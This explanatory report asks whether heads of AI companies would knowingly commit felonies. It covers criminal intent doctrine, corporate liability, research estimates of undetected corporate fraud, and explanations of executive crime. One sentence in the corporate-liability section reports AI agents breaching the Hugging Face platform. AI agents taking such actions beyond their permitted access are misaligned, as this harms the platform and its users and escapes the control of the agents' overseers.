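# Would the leaders of AI companies knowingly commit serious crimes? Executive crime, deterrence and the line between intent and negligence

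## What counts as a serious crime knowingly committed by a company's leader?

Executive crime is lawbreaking by people who run companies, in the course of running them. Familiar kinds include fraud, bribery, price-fixing and lying to regulators. Criminologists have studied it since the 1940s, mostly under the broader heading of white-collar crime. Economists and lawyers now also study why well-paid people with good reputations commit these crimes and what makes them stop. The same questions now apply to the leaders of companies that build the most capable AI systems. People often reassure others that these chief executives have far too much to lose to commit felonies.

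That reassurance needs a definite meaning before anyone can test it. People call many things crimes when they aren't, and many harms that look deliberate to outsiders count legally as carelessness. Most of the law below is American because most of the companies in question are.

### Crimes, civil violations and broken promises

Under *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the title of the U.S. Code that contains most federal criminal law, a felony is an offence with a maximum prison term of more than one year. An offence with a maximum of more than five days but no more than one year is a misdemeanour, and anything less is an infraction. The category depends on the maximum Congress allows, whatever sentence the judge imposes, so someone who gets probation for a crime with a five-year maximum still has a felony conviction.

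Civil violations are not crimes. A regulator or an injured person sues and usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. A defendant who loses may have to pay money or obey a court order, but does not go to prison for losing. The size of the payment doesn't reliably show which kind of case it was, since a billion-dollar penalty can be civil and a $50 fine can be criminal. The word "violation" can also confuse. In New Hampshire's criminal code, for instance, it means a minor offence that a person can commit without any guilty state of mind, while the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* requires one for every felony and misdemeanour.

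Breaking a promise can have different legal consequences even if the wording is the same. A company that publishes a safety commitment and later drops it has not committed an offence by that alone. If the promise was part of a contract, the other side can sue. If a leader made the promise to investors to get their money, and never meant to keep it, prosecutors can charge fraud, which is a felony.

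Food law has an even clearer example of a state of mind changing the grade of an offence. Under federal law in 1975, a person who let food become contaminated while holding it for sale faced up to one year in prison, which made the offence a misdemeanour. Doing so "with the intent to defraud or mislead" carried up to three years, which made it a felony.

### One product, four states of mind

Lawyers call the accused's mental state *mens rea*. The most widely used account of it is section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, wrote for state legislatures. The Code is not itself law, but *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews twenty-five states whose culpability rules it influenced, and the Supreme Court also cites its definitions. The Code lists four mental states, from most to least blameworthy: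 purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Under its rules, proof of a more blameworthy state always satisfies a requirement for a less blameworthy one, and where a statute names no mental state, prosecutors must prove at least recklessness.

Suppose the chief executive of a company that makes home batteries approves the release of a new model. Over the next year some of the packs catch fire and badly burn their owners. The versions below differ only in the executive's state of mind. The charges are those available in a state that has copied the Code's sections on assault and homicide, though real states' laws vary.

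A person acts **purposely** when the result is that person's "conscious object". Here, the executive wants the fires, perhaps because the first shipment is going to a hated rival. The charge is aggravated assault, which is a felony, or murder if someone dies. Hardly any corporate harm is purposeful in this sense.

**Knowledge.** The executive wants no one hurt, but has read and believes a test report estimating that one pack in 10,000 will catch fire. The company is shipping a million packs, so about a hundred fires are expected. Under the Code, a person knowingly causes a result when aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. Read literally, that definition covers this executive, who could face the same charges as before. It's less clear that a prosecutor would bring them. A firm that digs a long enough tunnel can also be practically certain that some worker will die, yet nobody calls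 its managers murderers, so it is disputed whether the definition is meant to cover statistical certainty that *somebody* will suffer. The more likely felony here is knowingly making a false statement, which the executive commits by telling a federal regulator that the packs passed their tests. The maximum sentence is five years, and the prosecutor doesn't have to prove who caused the burns.

**Recklessness** is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. To be criminal, it must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same position. Suppose two of forty sample battery packs overheat in the lab, and an engineer asks for a two-month delay to find out why. The executive reads the request, understands that there may be fires, and ships anyway to catch the holiday season. If someone dies, the charge is manslaughter, a felony. If people are only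 burned, the charge is usually a misdemeanour, either simple assault or reckless endangerment, but it rises to aggravated assault if the jury finds extreme indifference to human life. The word "unjustifiable" matters a great deal, because the Model Penal Code's test considers the nature and purpose of the conduct, so a defendant can argue that the product's benefits were worth the risk.

**Negligence.** No one warned the executive, who never asked whether the packs had been fire-tested, although every competitor tests theirs. The executive should have seen the risk and didn't. Under the Code, that failure must again be a gross departure from reasonable care, so criminal negligence is a good deal worse than the ordinary negligence that loses a civil suit. A death could bring a charge of negligent homicide, which is still a felony. If people were only injured, they would sue, but there would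 most likely be no crime, because the Code's assault section covers negligence only when the accused used a deadly weapon.

Whether an executive could face a murder charge or only a civil case can depend on which memo they read. This is why internal emails matter so much in corporate prosecutions.

The four mental states concern the facts, not knowledge of the law. Unless the statute provides otherwise, an executive who knows the packs will burn people is not excused by not knowing that selling them is an offence. The Code does allow a defence for someone who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proved wrong. This covers a court decision or a regulator's formal interpretation, for example, but not the opinion of the company's own lawyers.

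### Arranging not to know

Leaders of large organisations have some control over what they are told, so a rule that punished only actual knowledge would let them escape punishment by keeping bad news away. Courts address this with the doctrine of wilful blindness. Its standard modern statement comes from a civil case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces.

The French company SEB had a US patent on a fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong that had no US patent markings and copied everything except its looks. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell the lawyer that it was a copy. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and concluded that the fryer didn't infringe any.

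The Supreme Court held that liability required knowledge of the infringement, and that Pentalpha's conduct amounted to knowledge. It applied the doctrine of willful blindness, which it called well established in criminal law. Under that doctrine, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court rejected the lower court's standard, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", because a known risk is weaker than a high probability and indifference involves no active effort.

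A wilfully blind person has a stronger suspicion than a reckless one and acts to avoid confirming it. The battery executive who reads the engineer's request and ships anyway is reckless. An executive who is fairly sure the packs are dangerous, and tells the lab to cancel the remaining tests so that no report will exist, is wilfully blind. Merely failing to ask questions isn't wilful blindness. If the offence requires knowledge, a jury can convict the second executive but must acquit the first.

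The *Model Penal Code* is slightly harsher here. It treats a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false, and it does not require that they deliberately avoided finding out.

### The company's guilt and the leader's guilt

A company has no mind, so its guilt has to come from people, and under federal law it can come from almost anyone who works there. According to the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, which guides federal prosecutors, the government can hold a company liable only by showing that an employee or other agent committed the offence within the scope of their duties and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. This rule is called *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer".

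The standard for holding a company criminally liable for an employee's conduct is low. The company may be guilty even if it had a policy against the conduct or made no money from it. In one case cited in the guidance, Automated Medical Laboratories argued that a subsidiary's employee had broken the law out of personal ambition. An appeals court upheld the company's conviction anyway, reasoning that his advancement depended partly on the company's doing well. The employee's rank generally doesn't matter either, although vLex's *Corporations, Directors, And Officers* notes that some states count only the acts of directors or senior managers.

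All of this transfers guilt from a person to the company, but not from the company to everybody else in it. If a regional salesman bribes an official to win a contract, the company may be guilty of bribery while its chief executive, who has never heard of the salesman, is guilty of nothing. To convict the executive, prosecutors must prove the executive's own conduct, such as ordering the bribe or helping to hide it, and whatever mental state the offence requires. So the Justice Department tells its prosecutors to evaluate individuals separately, whatever happens to the company. A company's guilty plea to a felony is therefore weak evidence that its leader committed a crime.

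The scheme also assumes that some person at the bottom had a guilty mind that can be attributed upward. This is one reason lawyers find it hard to classify events like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks with little or no human direction) breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The exception for responsible officers

One American rule allows a chief executive to be convicted for what subordinates did, without proof that the executive knew about it. It began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments were mislabelled or adulterated. The jury couldn't agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the Court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that Congress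 had chosen to put the burden on people who could at least find out about the danger, since the public could not protect itself. Justice Murphy dissented, pointing out that nobody had claimed Dotterweich knew of the shipments. He wrote that guilt is personal, and that courts should not attribute it to someone who was unaware of doing wrong unless Congress has clearly told them to.

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the rule in *United States v. Park* (1975), which involved a much bigger company. John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rats in a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse too. When they inspected again in March 1972, after another letter, conditions had improved but some food was still contaminated.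 Park testified that he had delegated sanitation to dependable people and didn't believe he could have done anything more constructive. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the court fined him $50 on each.

The Court upheld the verdict but said that Park's job title alone was not enough to convict him. The government had to show that he had the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. An officer can argue that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. If he produces evidence of this, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. The earlier letter hurt Park's case because it showed that he had reason to distrust his system of delegation. Justice Stewart dissented over the jury instructions, but he agreed with the Court's standard, which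 he understood as negligence.

This is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which applies under public-welfare statutes that do not require awareness of wrongdoing. Park was convicted of a misdemeanour under it. At the time, a felony under the food statute required either intent to defraud or mislead, or a previous conviction. The doctrine gives executives a reason to check their warehouses, but a conviction under it is not evidence that the executive knew of the violation.

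### A British contrast

American law attributes a guilty individual's crime to the company. The UK has a different rule for deaths. Under the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care, meaning conduct "far below what can reasonably be expected". Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach, but no individual manager has to be guilty of an offence. The jury may consider whether attitudes and accepted practices inside the organisation encouraged the failure. If a customer died because the battery company's lab, sales team and board each did a poor job, this Act would fit the case better than the American rules.

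A company convicted of corporate manslaughter is fined, and the court can also order it to fix the problem and publicise the conviction. Section 18 of the Act rules out convicting any individual, including the company's leader, for helping to bring about the offence. But according to the government's explanatory note, individuals remain directly liable for their own offences, including gross negligence manslaughter.

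Britain has since moved closer to the American approach. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, as quoted by the law firm WFW, makes an organisation guilty of an offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the scope of their authority. The section is now in force and covers all criminal offences, according to *Section 250* (Hargreaves, 2026), and a company can't defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures in place.

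### The meaning used from here on

A company's leader *knowingly commits a serious crime* when they commit a felony, or order or help someone else to commit one, while aware of the facts that make it a crime or practically certain of the harmful result. An offence of similar weight under another country's law counts as a felony. Wilful blindness counts as awareness, and so does acting with the purpose of causing the harm, which is worse than merely knowing about it. The leader need not know that the conduct is illegal.

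This definition excludes reckless and negligent crimes, even when they are felonies and people die. It also excludes a company's own convictions, convictions under the responsible corporate officer doctrine without proof of knowledge, civil violations and broken promises. A leader could do enormous damage without meeting the definition, but it matches the reassurance, which is about people weighing what they stand to lose. Someone who never noticed the risk had nothing to weigh. A reckless leader does see the danger and could be deterred by the threat of prison, so this report covers recklessness separately wherever the evidence allows.

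## How often do executives commit serious crimes?

People mostly make the reassuring argument in conversation, and nobody seems to have published a standard version of it about AI companies. A related idea came up in an online dispute over whether the people who build AI at the leading companies are evil. One participant said that violent and non-violent crime overlap a good deal. Another guessed in reply that crime is associated with impulsiveness, low intelligence and lack of money, but did not use this to defend chief executives.

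A strong argument that the heads of leading AI companies rarely commit serious crimes would start with what they have to lose. They are rich and admired, and a felony conviction would put all of that at risk for a gain they hardly need. Company lawyers can tell them in advance which plans are criminal, so few felonies should happen by accident, and the lawyers can often find a legal route to most of what the executive wants. An executive who ignored the lawyers would still have to get past directors, outside auditors and many employees, any of whom might go to the authorities. People who reach these jobs have also spent decades planning ahead and controlling their tempers, while more impulsive rivals dropped out. Finally, prosecutors would love to convict a famous executive but rarely do, which suggests that few of them commit serious crimes.

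These claims support one another. An unusually greedy executive may still fear the auditors, and one who could deceive them may be too cautious to try. One reckless billionaire therefore doesn't refute the argument. But wealth, lawyers, auditors and temperament are only reasons to expect little crime. Only the rarity of convictions is offered as evidence of how much crime executives actually commit, and it is good evidence only if convictions are a decent measure of crime.

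*Corporate Crime and Punishment* points out that the US government does not measure corporate crime rates, although it measures the rates of most other crime. Researchers have had to make their own counts, which can mislead if they mix civil violations with felonies, miss undetected crimes, or attribute a company's actions to its leader.

### Counting decisions against companies

Edwin Sutherland, the American sociologist who coined the term "white-collar crime", made the first big count. His *White Collar Crime* (1949) covers the 70 largest US manufacturing, mining and mercantile corporations over their whole lives, which averaged about 45 years. According to the criminologist Simpson's summary, he found 980 decisions against these companies, an average of 14 each, and 97.1% of the companies had at least two. The companies' names appeared only in the unexpurgated edition, Sutherland (1983).

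Criminal courts made only 158 of the 980 decisions. Nearly all the rest came from administrative commissions (361), civil courts (298) and courts of equity (129), which issue orders such as injunctions. Over the 45 years, companies averaged about one adverse decision every three years, and about one from a criminal court every twenty years.

Sutherland thought the small criminal share was misleading. *Is "White Collar Crime" Crime?* (Sutherland, 1945) looked at a narrower set of 547 decisions under laws on antitrust, false advertising, labour relations, and patents, copyrights and trademarks. Criminal courts had made 49 of them, but he argued that 473 were really findings that a crime had taken place. He counted an act as a crime if the law describes it as socially harmful and provides a penalty for it, whether or not anybody imposes the penalty. The Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, made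 violations a misdemeanour but also let the government ask for an injunction instead of prosecuting. In Sutherland's view, the gentler procedure spared businesses the stigma of crime, even though a company that fixed prices had done the same thing either way.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Sociological Origins of "White-Collar Crime"* objects that Sutherland equated regulators' adverse decisions with criminal convictions. He may well have been right about the word "crime", but his count doesn't show how often executives knowingly commit felonies. He conceded that some of the agencies did not require proof of criminal intent, so those agencies' decisions can't establish that anyone acted knowingly, even though his book calls the offences "deliberate". The antitrust and food-labelling laws he relied on also defined misdemeanours, not felonies.

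In the 1970s the criminologists Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager led a much larger count. They looked for every action that 24 federal agencies took in 1975 and 1976 against 582 of the biggest publicly owned US corporations, leaving out sectors such as banking and utilities. More than 60% of the companies faced at least one new action in those two years, and one company faced 62. Clinard and Yeager thought they had missed at least a third of the government's actions.

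Clinard and Yeager counted any act that the state punished, under any kind of law, not only serious crimes. More than three-quarters of the actions concerned manufacturing, the environment or labour, and over 85% of the sanctions were administrative. Almost half of the manufacturers had at least one violation that the researchers ranked as serious or moderate, which is worrying, but these violations weren't necessarily felonies. Financial and trade violations, which would include fraud and price-fixing, turned up at only 5 to 10% of the companies. Because 40% of the companies had no action against them, Clinard and Yeager concluded that a large company doesn't have to break the law to compete.

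### Fraud that nobody has found

Enforcement counts also leave out offences the authorities never noticed. In 1947 Lowell Mason, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote that about the only thing keeping businessmen out of federal trouble was the law of averages, because enforcement was so haphazard. To test this claim, researchers need a way to count undetected offences.

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave researchers a way to estimate how much corporate misconduct goes undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including the energy company Enron, and went under soon after Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Its clients had to find new auditors at a time when journalists, investors and short-sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) were suspicious of them all. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How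 pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated this as a natural experiment. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed everything they had done, then comparing the misconduct found at these companies with that found elsewhere would show how much normally stays hidden.

The three economists studied companies with more than $750 million in assets, of which 353 were former Andersen clients and 2,404 were not. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The published results imply that about 14.4% of the former Andersen clients issued restatements, which are corrections to accounts already published, for reasons other than clerical errors, against 4.9% of the other companies. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so ordinary scrutiny catches about a third of this misconduct. The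 same division gives 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed, but there were only 21 such cases, about seven of them at former Andersen clients. Combining the two measures, the economists estimate a detection rate of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

Getting from there to the total amount of fraud takes one more division:

*share of companies committing fraud = share committing fraud that comes to light ÷ share of frauds that come to light*

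In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that eventually led to a shareholder lawsuit. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that are detected, suggests that about 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, with a confidence interval from 7% to 14%. The same method gives 41% for accounting violations, though the economists warn that many of those may not have mattered much.

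Both assumptions behind the 10% estimate could be wrong, but the economists checked the first with some care. On eight measures of fraud or likely fraud, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies before the scandal. From 2004 to 2006, when the suspicion had faded, misconduct surfaced at statistically indistinguishable rates in the two groups. The second assumption is surely a little wrong, because even intense scrutiny leaves some misconduct undetected. That error would make the true rate higher than 10%, so the economists call their figure a lower bound.

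The figure is a lower bound on fraud, though, only if the lawsuits were about real fraud. To remove frivolous cases, the economists left out those that judges dismissed or that companies settled for less than $3 million. But the remaining cases also ended in settlements, so no court ruled on what anyone intended. The economists acknowledge this limit, writing, "Where we cannot deliver is on intent."

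Dyck, Morse and Zingales also applied a detection rate from accounting misconduct to securities fraud of every kind. The lawsuits' own detection rate was 0.47, which would give an estimate of 7% instead of 10%. They argue that 0.47 is too high because a new auditor was unlikely to discover something like the price-fixing between the auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's, which led to one of the lawsuits in their earlier data. This is reasonable, but it is a judgement. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2014), put detection at one quarter and fraud at one company in seven.

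Researchers using other methods have mostly reached similar or higher figures. The estimates that Dyck and colleagues collect include 10 to 15% for companies newly listed on a stock exchange and 18% from a statistical model for detecting suspicious accounts. In another model, 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6% of the manipulation is detected, but this manipulation is closer to the broad category of accounting violations than to fraud.

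### What companies find when they investigate themselves

Companies also keep their own records of misconduct, which outsiders rarely see. Soltes (2019), in *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct*, used confidential files from three multinationals with an average of about 96,000 employees. The companies' own investigators confirmed an average of 128 cases per company in 2017, according to figures quoted in the newsletter Corporate Crime Reporter (*Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*). Of these, 18 were bribery, 16 were accounting or reporting fraud, and the other 94 included environmental violations and abuse of workers' rights.

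Almost none of this was public. The broadest public database of violations listed an average of two cases per company for that year, and none of the three companies appeared in the year's Justice Department, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or securities-fraud records. Because three companies that agreed to share their files are a tiny, non-random sample, Soltes compared them with data from a firm that runs whistleblowing hotlines for 5,779 companies. Those data implied about 124 confirmed cases a year at a company of the same size.

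Soltes also calculated that, in a given year, a public company has about a 0.5% chance of a criminal sanction from the Justice Department, a 1.1% chance of an SEC accounting action, and nearly a 5% chance of a securities lawsuit. Compared with the internal files, these rates suggest that a clean public record is weak evidence that a company followed the law.

The 34 cases of bribery and fraud among 96,000 employees don't show that the people at the top are criminals. They amount to roughly one case for every 2,800 people, and a salesman who bribes a customs officer counts the same as a finance chief who invents revenue. In a company that large, somebody will be committing a crime in most weeks even if its leader is honest.

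### From the company to its leader

All of these counts have the same problem, because they measure companies rather than individual executives. Sutherland gives an extreme example, an antitrust case in which a court convicted several car manufacturers but acquitted all their directors and executives. He took this to show that companies shield their managers from responsibility, but the verdict is equally consistent with no single executive having done enough, or known enough, to be guilty.

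Clinard and Yeager found 56 executives with federal convictions across their 582 corporations and 101 large subsidiaries. If all of those convictions date from the two years of the study, courts convicted about four executives a year for every hundred companies. A large company has dozens of executives, and several of the 56 came from a single price-fixing conspiracy in the carton industry, so the rate for chief executives alone must have been far lower. The reassuring argument is right that courts rarely convict chief executives.

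None of these researchers measured how often chief executives knowingly commit felonies. The best we can do is start from the estimate for companies and state the assumptions needed to apply it to chief executives.

### A rough rate for one chief executive

Suppose 10% of large companies are committing fraud at any one time, and each fraud lasts three years. Then about 3.3% of companies must start a fraud each year to keep the total steady. If the chief executive knows of the fraud in 30% of cases, about 1% of chief executives start a knowing fraud each year. A chief executive who stays in the job for seven years then has a 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%, chance of doing so at least once.

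Only the first input is a research finding. Dyck and colleagues' exact estimate is 10.2%, which barely changes the answer. The three years, the 30% and the seven years are assumptions. The calculation also implicitly assumes that every alleged fraud was a felony committed by someone. The answer changes as follows when the inputs vary, first one at a time and then together.

| Change to the inputs | Start a knowing fraud each year | At least once in seven years |
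|---|---|---|
| None (10.2% of companies, three years, 30% know) | 1.0% | 7% |
| 7% of companies are committing fraud | 0.7% | 5% |
| 14% of companies are committing fraud | 1.4% | 9% |
| A fraud lasts 1.9 years | 1.6% | 11% |
| The chief executive knows in 10% of cases | 0.3% | 2% |
| The chief executive knows in 70% of cases | 2.4% | 16% |
| Only half of the alleged frauds were felonies | 0.5% | 4% |
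| Every low value together | 0.1% | under 1% |
| Every high value together | 5% | 31% |

The data give some support to the figure used for the length of a fraud. Dividing the total years of fraud in Dyck and colleagues' study by the number of frauds gives an average of about 3.0 years for the cases in which the SEC took action and 1.9 years for the shareholder lawsuits. Since the 10.2% comes from the lawsuits, 1.9 years is arguably the better match, and 11% the better estimate. But undetected frauds may last longer than detected ones, which would lower the estimate again.

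The estimate depends most on how often the chief executive knows about the fraud, which is also the input with the least evidence behind it. It would be hard to hide a fraud in a small company's headline accounts from the chief executive who presents them to investors, but easy to hide a distant subsidiary's false sales figure. The 30% is a guess at the average across such cases.

The formula's 7% could be too high or too low. It treats all chief executives as equally likely to offend, but if a minority commit fraud repeatedly, fewer than 7% account for the same number of frauds. It also leaves out chief executives who inherit a fraud and knowingly continue it. And it covers only conduct that could lead to a securities lawsuit. This includes some bribery and price-fixing, because shareholders sue when a company conceals them, but not the many felonies that never affect a share price.

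### What "rarely" can mean

The claim that "executives rarely commit felonies" is fair if it means that most chief executives never commit one. Under the starting assumptions, 93 out of 100 chief executives would go seven years without starting a knowing fraud. Even with all the high values in the table, about 69 would.

The chance that a chief executive will knowingly commit fraud is too large to ignore, particularly when several companies are involved. If five chief executives each have a 7% chance of starting a knowing fraud over seven years, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them does it is about 30%.

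A clean record does little to lower the odds that a company is committing fraud. If 10.2% of companies are committing fraud and 3.4% are committing fraud that will eventually come to light, then about 7% of the companies that are never caught are committing fraud, compared with about 10% of all companies.

The calculation also covers only one kind of crime, misleading investors, in public companies around the turn of the century. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on corporate accounts, and Dyck and colleagues say they can't tell whether it reduced fraud. The calculated rate is an even poorer guide to crimes with few precedents, such as using AI to seize power.

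The chief executives behind these figures also had money and reputations to lose. They had boards, outside auditors and expensive lawyers, although Sutherland observed that such lawyers also advise clients on which methods they can use with relative impunity. They had gone through the same long selection for patience and self-control. About one large company in ten was committing fraud even with whatever restraint all this provides. Anyone arguing that the leaders of AI companies are much safer than that rate suggests would need to show that they differ from other chief executives in some way besides having a lot to lose.

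## Why do successful executives break the law?

Most executives who end up in court had been careful people for decades, and were promoted partly for that reason. Researchers' several explanations for why they broke the law differ mainly over what the executives were thinking at the time. This matters because the reassuring argument assumes that a chief executive tempted by a felony will think about prison and disgrace and decide against it. Someone who acts on impulse doesn't consider those consequences, and someone who slides into fraud may not consider them until they already have something to hide.

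### Did they weigh the costs?

Prosecutors tend to describe executive crime as calculated. *The Psychology of White-Collar Criminals* (2018), a reposted essay by Soltes, quotes a 1976 *Wall Street Journal* article that contrasts desperate muggers with "suite criminals", who supposedly offend only after working out the benefits and costs. The economist Gary Becker developed the academic version of this idea, that people commit a crime when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. If executives behave this way, we would expect them to break the law mainly when the gain is large and detection is unlikely, to plan the concealment before they start, and to stop when the odds get worse.

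Soltes had studied under Becker and expected to find this kind of reasoning. *A Harvard Professor Studied Infamous White-Collar Criminals. Here's What He Learned* (Parloff, 2016) reports that he got to know close to 50 convicted executives, mostly through letters, emails and phone calls. But Soltes told the online magazine ProMarket that however hard he looked, he mostly couldn't find the calculation. A chapter of his book *Why they do it* (2016) takes its title from an executive's remark, "I never once thought of the costs versus rewards".

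Soltes's best example is Sam Waksal, who ran the biotech company ImClone. After getting bad news about the business, Waksal phoned his daughter and told her to sell her shares. He was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and she held a couple of million in stock. Regulators routinely look for this kind of trade. Waksal told Soltes he was at a loss to explain why he did it.

Soltes calls such decisions failures of intuition. People usually avoid hurting others because it feels wrong, but that feeling is weak when the victims are distant strangers. He says he never worried that these executives would take $5 from his wallet, though some had taken far more from his retirement account by defrauding companies whose shares he owned. Very few of them felt much remorse. The financier Bernard Madoff, who stole from family and friends, struck him as an exception, less empathetic than the rest.

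These interviews are good evidence that some executives don't stop to think, but weaker evidence about how many. Soltes himself notes that his subjects are the ones who got caught. Executives who calculate well are less likely to be caught and interviewed, and convicted executives may prefer to remember themselves as thoughtless rather than scheming. One chapter of his book, subtitled "the triumph of reason", is about deliberate offenders.

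The interviews don't refute Becker either. Soltes points out that Becker meant his model to predict behaviour, and that lawyers and criminologists later turned it into a description of how criminals think. Drivers slow down near a speed camera without working out the expected fine. An executive could respond to the risk of prison in the same way, although it evidently didn't deter Waksal.

### Small misstatements that grow

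Accounting fraud often begins with something much less serious. In *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, Schrand and Zechman (2012) read the enforcement documents on 49 companies the SEC had accused of misstating their accounts. In 13 cases, the documents described the intent that a fraud claim requires, usually for personal gain. In a 2011 summary, Schrand and Zechman put Enron and Tyco in this group. The other 36 cases began with an optimistic figure, which might have been an honest misjudgement or a small deliberate overstatement that the executive expected to make up later.

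Earnings reported early can't be reported again, which can trap an executive into borrowing more each year. Imagine a company that earns $100 million every year but wants to show growth of $5 million a year. In the first year it reports $105 million by counting $5 million of next year's earnings. In the second year it has only $95 million left to report and needs $110 million, so it must borrow $15 million from the year after. The amount it must borrow grows to $30 million in the third year and $50 million in the fourth. The executive who approved the first $5 million may have believed that sales were about to pick up, but by the fourth year nobody who understands the accounts could believe that.

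Schrand and Zechman suspected overconfidence, but their evidence is mixed. The executives at the 36 companies resembled those at similar companies in education and gender. But they received less performance-related pay, which some economic models associate with overconfidence, and their companies were hiring while results declined. The link was stronger in a separate sample of 92 software and hardware companies, though the SEC had acted against only eight of them.

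This explanation suggests that the threat of punishment is strongest at the wrong time. At first, the executive doesn't think there is a crime to be punished for. Later, the executive knows there is and meets the definition of knowingly committing a serious crime, but stopping means admitting that the earlier figures were false.

### Learning from colleagues

Sutherland thought that executives learn crime in much the same way as they learn the rest of the job. *White collar Criminality* (Sutherland, 1940) describes graduates who leave college with some idealism and land in businesses where lawbreaking is "practically a folkway". Competitors who break the law may also push a businessman who wants to obey it into copying them. If Sutherland is right, offences should cluster in particular companies and industries, and many of the people who commit them should think of what they are doing as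 normal.

Learned norms can also discourage crime, but they seem to weaken unless they are reinforced. Rajat Gupta and Anil Kumar had spent decades at the consulting firm McKinsey, which trains its people to guard clients' secrets. Both were convicted of passing secrets to a hedge fund manager. Kumar passed on secrets from McKinsey's clients, and Gupta passed on secrets from the bank Goldman Sachs, where he was a director. Soltes thinks the norms of the manager's world had replaced McKinsey's surprisingly fast.

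People who still believe in the law need a way to excuse themselves from it. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, listed five excuses:

- it wasn't my responsibility;
- nobody was really hurt;
- the victim deserved it;
- my accusers are worse;
- I did it for others, to whom I owed a higher loyalty.

Sykes and Matza argued that people often have an excuse ready before they offend, and that it makes the offence possible by switching off guilt in advance. They were writing about juvenile delinquents, but other researchers have used such excuses to explain fraud and embezzlement, according to *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*. The executives Soltes interviewed tended to excuse themselves by pointing to offenders they thought were worse. The insider traders looked down on the people who had faked accounts, who looked down on those who ran Ponzi schemes, who pointed to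 the bankers of the financial crisis. Soltes spoke to them after they had been convicted, though, so the interviews can't show that the excuses came before the crimes.

Kutter's dissertation, which used enforcement actions by more than 50 US federal agencies, found that the likelihood, frequency and severity of a company's misconduct depend partly on who its chief executive is. Ability doesn't seem to be much of a safeguard, since companies with more able chief executives had more non-financial misconduct, such as labour and environmental offences, and about the same amount of financial misconduct.

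### Drifting into danger without breaking the rules

Some disasters that look like crimes may involve no knowing wrongdoing. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. NASA had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights, and the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had advised against flying. A presidential commission concluded that NASA managers under schedule pressure had broken the agency's own safety rules.

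The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose the Challenger disaster as an example of organisational misconduct, but changed her mind after more than a year in the archives (Vaughan 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). She found that the supposed violations she examined had followed the rules. For instance, the commission that investigated the disaster was angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint, which it took to mean that he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that permitted an exception after an extra engineering review.

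Vaughan called what happened the normalization of deviance. Engineers would find unexpected damage after a flight, treat it as a possible danger, analyse it, and classify it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight came back safely, that decision became a precedent for accepting slightly more damage. Managers and engineers agreed on these decisions for years. The reviews that should have stopped them were based on less information at each successive level, going from a day of argument over thick packages of charts to ten minutes on two pages.

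The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. In legal terms that would be recklessness, because the players know there is a bullet. On Vaughan's account the managers sincerely believed the launches were safe, which would make them negligent at worst. Allinson objects in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* that Vaughan treats the managers as cogs. The objection is strongest for the final night, when the managers heard the engineers' warnings and decided to launch anyway. Still, Vaughan's theory is useful because, unlike the others, it predicts that people who don't think they are doing anything wrong will leave the evidence in the files, where investigators can read it.

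### Volkswagen: a fraud written into software

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and cut emissions during them. The cars polluted far more on the road. When the company pleaded guilty to three US felonies in 2017, it accepted an account in which supervisors realised in 2006 that their new engine couldn't meet American limits and still attract enough buyers. Engineers then designed the software to cheat the tests. After researchers measured high emissions on the road in 2014, employees gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company in September 2015, and Volkswagen has since paid more than €33 billion in fines and compensation, according to Newswav's *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025).

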